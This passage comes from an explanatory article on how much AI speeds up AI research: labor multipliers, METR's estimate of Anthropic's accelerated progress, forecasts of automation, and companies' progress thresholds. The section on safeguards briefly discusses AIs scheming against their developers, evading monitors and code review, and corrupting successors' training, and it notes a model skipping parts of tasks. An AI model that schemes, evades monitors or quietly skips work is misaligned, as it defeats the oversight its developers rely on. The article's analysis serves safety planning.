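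Researchers may also write code that is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The model already assumes that additional code has diminishing value, so this lowers the estimate only if people write more marginal code than is rational. That is possible, since coding with AI can be fun. This is probably the weakest point of the approach, because Kwa infers the code's value from researchers' decision to write it.

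On the other hand, he assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also speeds up the rest of the work by 1.3x, the 2.8x becomes 3.2x.

### Measuring the pace of progress

An evaluator can look at how fast a company's models are improving instead of asking what people's work is worth. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3x nor 3x would have surprised them.

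The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including unreleased models raises the estimate, which was about 1.7 in an earlier version without the newest internal models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

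The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger.

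The estimate falls to 1.4x when models from all developers are included. METR says the gap may exist because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. In the first case, Anthropic's progress has accelerated less than the 1.9x estimate implies.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

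Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent competitors from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. This is plausible, since details about what makes research faster are commercially valuable, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. Readers also have some reason to want more than the company's public summary. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x.

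### From doubled progress to labor

Cotra works out in three steps how much AI must have sped up researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress.

Cotra starts with algorithms, since AI does not speed up the growth of training runs. If algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 3 times as fast if they account for half. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, she uses a range of 2–3x.

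She then assumes that labor and compute for experiments are about equally important, which makes the labor multiplier the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4–9x.

Finally, she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the doubled pace. She estimates that after several months, the necessary labor multiplier would be perhaps 10x, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. This step matters because METR compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, whereas labor acceleration compares it with what the same staff could achieve today without AI. Without AI, those staff would probably be slower than in the past, because the easy ideas are gone.

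Cotra finds the 10x estimate surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. This adds little support for the 10x estimate, since the staff were estimating how much faster they did their own work.

Greenblatt's 2026 formula gives lower figures because it leaves out the last step. He published the result for a doubling of progress at his best-guess labor exponent. The other entries below come from solving the same formula for labor, assuming that AI causes all the acceleration. The columns use his best-guess exponent and his two alternatives.

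| Overall speed-up | Labor needed, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 (his best guess) | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | about 3.5x | about 2x | about 1.7x |
| 2x | about 21x | about 5.3x | about 3.7x |
| 3x | about 100x | about 12x | about 7.2x |

The 100x figure is well outside the range for which Greenblatt offers the formula. Even without that figure, two people who agree that progress has doubled could infer labor multipliers as different as 4x and 21x if they disagree about how much compute limits research. Inferring labor from progress therefore brings back the dispute that Greenblatt designed the measure to avoid.

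AI probably did not cause all of the acceleration, either. Using METR's 80%, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this requires a labor multiplier of about 3.7x, or more with Cotra's allowance for harder ideas. So Anthropic had probably passed 3x by October 2026. But if the 1.4x from all developers' models is more accurate, the multiplier could still be about 2x. Both figures are higher than Greenblatt's estimate from April, when, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

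### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

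This does not show that Google DeepMind's labor multiplier is 1x. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.5x multiplier would make overall progress only about 1.17 times as fast, which would be hard to see in an index as noisy as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind may also be behind the other companies. In April, Greenblatt expected Anthropic to be getting a larger engineering speed-up than OpenAI. He expected Google DeepMind's speed-up to be substantially smaller than OpenAI's because he thought Google's models were much worse at coding and at working as agents.

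At the end of November, The News International reported on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the situation changed within weeks or AI's help mostly made up for ideas getting harder to find. In the second case, the index would rise at its old rate, even though the company's researchers could no longer maintain that rate without AI.

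## How are the levels used in forecasts and safety planning?

Forecasters use labor multipliers to replace vague predictions with numbers and dates, and safety researchers use the levels to specify how capable an AI a safeguard must work against. AI companies' own rules mostly set thresholds based on the pace of AI progress instead.

### Forecasts with a multiplier

In January 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance that, by January 2027, an AI company would be getting a 10x labor speed-up from AI already in use across the company. His estimate would have been about 25% if he had allowed some extra time for people to adopt the AI.

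The forecast comes true only if AI is as useful to the company as a tenfold speed-up of its staff. One could ask well-informed managers whether they would give up AI to have their staff work five times as fast, and if they would, the forecast failed.

With a month to go, whether the forecast comes true depends on how one converts faster AI progress into a speedup of research labor. Greenblatt's formula, applied to METR's findings about Anthropic, gives about 3.7x, which would make the forecast clearly wrong. Cotra's rough estimate of 10x would make it right. One critic of the forecast had allowed for 2x, which now looks too low, though the lowest estimates of Anthropic's acceleration are still consistent with it. Using a multiplier made the disagreement precise, but nobody can yet tell whether the forecast will prove correct.

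Later in 2025, Greenblatt considered AIs that could at best succeed about half the time at self-contained engineering tasks that take a person at an AI company eight hours. He expected such AIs to be as useful as making engineers about 2x faster, and to speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.15x. He gave a 15% chance that they would more than double the pace of overall progress. Nearly half of that 15% came from the possibility that they would help in ways that don't resemble employees' work, such as generating huge amounts of better training data.

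Anthropic's pace has since roughly doubled, but that doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the company's AIs may be well past 8-hour tasks. Greenblatt's dates were too late. He extrapolated that AI would make overall progress about 1.15 times as fast around the start of 2027 and would take about three years to make it twice as fast. By October 2026, AI was probably already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

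He also used multipliers to test a prediction by Anthropic. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. To do this, he compressed the timeline of the scenario *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. The last column below adds the nearest estimates made since.

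| Date | Speed-up of research engineers if Anthropic was right | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.4x at the start of 2026 (Greenblatt) |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | 1.75x at Anthropic in April (Greenblatt) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | About 2.5x for all research work (Kwa) |
| September 2026 | About 5x | About 3.7x for all labor in October (Greenblatt's formula with METR's findings) |
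| December 2026 | Full automation of research engineering | None yet |
| February 2027 | Full automation of AI R&D | None yet |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | None yet |

Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 was only about 6% likely, and expected AI to speed up research engineering by perhaps 2x by then. The later estimates are surprisingly close to the fast timeline. The last two may be even closer than they appear, because they cover all research labor, which AI probably speeds up less than engineering.

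This is some evidence for Anthropic's prediction, but the hardest steps come at the end. Within three months, engineers would have to go from working 5x faster to being unnecessary, and the rest of AI research would have to follow two months later. According to Brinsa, METR's account of Anthropic in October still mainly described AI helping people, with early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training. Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AIs obviously could not automate AI R&D, other scientific research done remotely or most remote office work.

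### The 2026 updates

In spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He explained the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). AIs had completed software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the results could be checked easily and with few resources. He had expected the task length at which AIs succeed 50% of the time to be about 4 times longer for such projects than on METR's tests, but it was around 20 times longer.

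Little AI research consists of such projects, because experiments are expensive and choosing and interpreting them takes judgment. But Greenblatt believed that a lot of progress came from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would still speed it up a great deal. This is close to his 2024 description of a 3x AI.

The forecast depends on what "full automation" means. Greenblatt gave a 26% chance of reaching the point where firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. Cotra's definition allows a slowdown of up to 25%. He gave a 30% chance of reaching "AI R&D parity", a milestone he took from Cotra. A company reaches parity when it would do better to fire everyone working on AI R&D than to go back to the AIs of 2020. Greenblatt's median date for parity was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030.

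In April, Greenblatt also wrote for Redwood Research about how his forecasts would change if Mythos really gave Anthropic a 4x labor multiplier. His median wait for an AI that could take over coding would fall from 4 years to about 1.3, and his median wait for parity would fall from 5 years to about 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, and much less from faster progress afterward. He was using the multiplier to estimate how far away full automation was.

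Anthropic may have come close to 4x by October. If we count the same waits from that month, automated coding would arrive in early 2028 and parity in spring 2029, about two years earlier than his spring median. This calculation is crude, because reaching 4x in October is less surprising than reaching it in April would have been. Cotra, whom Greenblatt helped with modeling, drew a stronger conclusion in November. She thinks METR's findings, taken naively, imply much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected, and that extrapolating a compounding acceleration would put superintelligence within a year.

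### Milestones named after jobs

*AI 2027* instead defines its milestones by the jobs that AI takes over, then estimates how much faster AI research would go. It estimates that algorithmic progress would be 5 times as fast once a superhuman coder takes over the coding at an AI company. A superhuman AI researcher takes over the rest of the research as well. The AI Futures Project's successor model uses an "Automated Coder" and a version of TEDAI as milestones.

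The multiplier in *AI 2027* applies to algorithmic progress rather than labor, so it can't be compared directly with the 3x and 10x in Greenblatt's levels. By Greenblatt's 2026 formula, making algorithmic progress 5 times as fast, as the superhuman coder would, takes a labor multiplier of about 19x. The superhuman coder would therefore be well past a 10x AI, even though its name refers only to coding.

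It is easier to tell whether AI has taken over a job than to measure a multiplier, since a company knows whether it still needs people to write code. Defining a milestone by a job also keeps it separate from its effect. If AI took over all coding and the pace of algorithmic progress only doubled, the forecasters would be wrong about the multiplier, but the milestone would still have been reached. A 10x AI doesn't allow this separation because it is defined by its effect on labor. However, job milestones don't cover the period when AI helps a great deal but hasn't replaced anyone, which is where Anthropic has been in 2026.

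By spring 2026 Greenblatt was giving dates for AI R&D parity, the Automated Coder and TEDAI, rather than for 3x or 10x AIs. He estimated a median of about 1.75 years from parity to TEDAI, if parity came before 2035, but his median dates for the two were around 3.5 years apart. These figures are consistent because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median further back.

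### Which safeguards work at which level?

The levels let people specify which AIs a safety claim is about. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete would be scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. Such AIs are roughly at the TEDAI level, so the 25% is not an estimate for a 3x AI. The claim in the title of another of his posts, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, also depends on which level the timelines refer to, because a company has to prove much less to show that a 3x AI is safe than to show the same for TEDAI.

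The safeguards needed for code review, for example, can change with the AI's level. People still work closely with a 3x AI, so a good reviewer has a fair chance of noticing bad or malicious code. The main difficulty is the amount of code. A 10x AI may work alone for days, so people could check only samples of its work. The company would need other AIs to monitor the rest, and some reason to trust them. TEDAI can out-think any reviewer, so the company would need good evidence that the AI's goals are acceptable, or restrictions that hold even if they aren't.

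Greenblatt ran into an early version of this problem when he tried to automate safety research. He wrote for Redwood Research that Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, so he had to build checks around it. The checks worked partly because he could tell what was missing. His system could eventually do straightforward pieces of research that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but poor judgment remained the main obstacle. This matters for planning because a company's multiplier may be lower for safety research than for making AI more capable. If so, safety work falls behind capabilities work as AI improves, even if the company keeps the same share of staff on safety.

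The levels can also keep people from confusing an early stage of automation with a later one. In 2025 Greenblatt predicted that people would make two such mistakes once engineers were about 3x faster. Some would declare that the "intelligence explosion" had already happened and been harmless. Others, particularly inside AI companies, would keep announcing that full automation was months away. His own prediction of a dramatic speed-up was about AIs that could automate research engineering cheaply and about 30 times faster than people, so the lack of a dramatic speed-up at 3x would not count against it.

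However, a level is a poor guide to abilities that matter little for AI research. In spring 2026, Greenblatt put Anthropic well below 3x but already found AIs quite good at hacking on their own. Someone deciding how to confine an AI has to test its hacking ability separately.

### Thresholds on progress

The rules that companies have adopted or considered mostly refer to progress. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposed that companies treat an AI as very dangerous if it could make their software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A company that used to halve the compute it needed for a given capability every 12 months would then do so every 4 months. After a year, better training algorithms alone would have the same effect as using eight times as much compute, which Davidson compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without a bigger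 training run.

Davidson wants companies to act earlier, at 2x. He thinks a company should pause if it makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. If AI is very likely the reason, one year's worth in six months is enough. An AI might pass 2x too quickly for anyone to notice, so he also proposes testing new models on, for example, ten research tasks. A company could argue that a model unable to do five of them would not speed up progress much.

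To continue, the company would need security that could stop a government from stealing its models, and enough alignment work, confinement and monitoring to prevent a misaligned AI from corrupting the training of its successors. A responsible outside organization would have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Davidson also suggests a speed limit on AI development, with an exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

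By Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes a labor multiplier of about 3.5x, and tripling it takes about 7.4x. Under Davidson's thresholds, a company would therefore have to stop soon after reaching a 3x AI and would pass the danger threshold before reaching a 10x AI. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of overall progress, falls between Davidson's two, at about 5.3x. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, Anthropic has probably passed Davidson's warning sign.

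Anthropic's position changed quickly in November 2026. At the start of the month, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August assessment. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the early-warning line, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. On November 9, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

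### Why use progress instead of labor?

A regulator has good reasons to prefer a threshold on the pace of AI progress. The pace determines how much time is left, and an evaluator can estimate it from a series of models without asking employees to imagine working without AI. The pace also reflects kinds of help from AI that Greenblatt's definition leaves out.

But measuring progress detects AI's effect late. In Greenblatt's model, a 3x AI speeds up overall progress by only about 1.55x, which is well within the uncertainty of Anthropic's index, so a company could pass 3x before anyone was sure that its progress had sped up at all. Anthropic dealt with the delay by including its expectations about future models, but this relies on the kind of judgment that measuring progress was supposed to replace. METR had found a related gap in Anthropic's February argument, which overlooked the possibility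 that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

A progress threshold doesn't avoid the need to assess AI's effect on labor either. Both Davidson and Anthropic require that AI plausibly be the cause of the acceleration, and Davidson suggests resolving doubts about this with randomized trials and staff surveys, which are also used to estimate labor multipliers. The pace of progress is also a poor guide to which safeguards would work. A company could slow its progress by growing its training runs more slowly, but the AI it already had would be just as good at evading a monitor. It seems best to use progress to decide when a company has to act, and something closer to Greenblatt's levels to decide what it has to do.

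An editor of an introductory AI safety page found the levels too niche and could not say why readers should care about them. That objection is reasonable for newcomers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up METR's finding in one sentence, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Explaining a labor multiplier of 3.7x would have taken several paragraphs, and most readers would have learned little more from it.

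The objection is weaker for people who make forecasts or write safety rules, because they need to know how close AI is to replacing researchers and which safeguards would still work.
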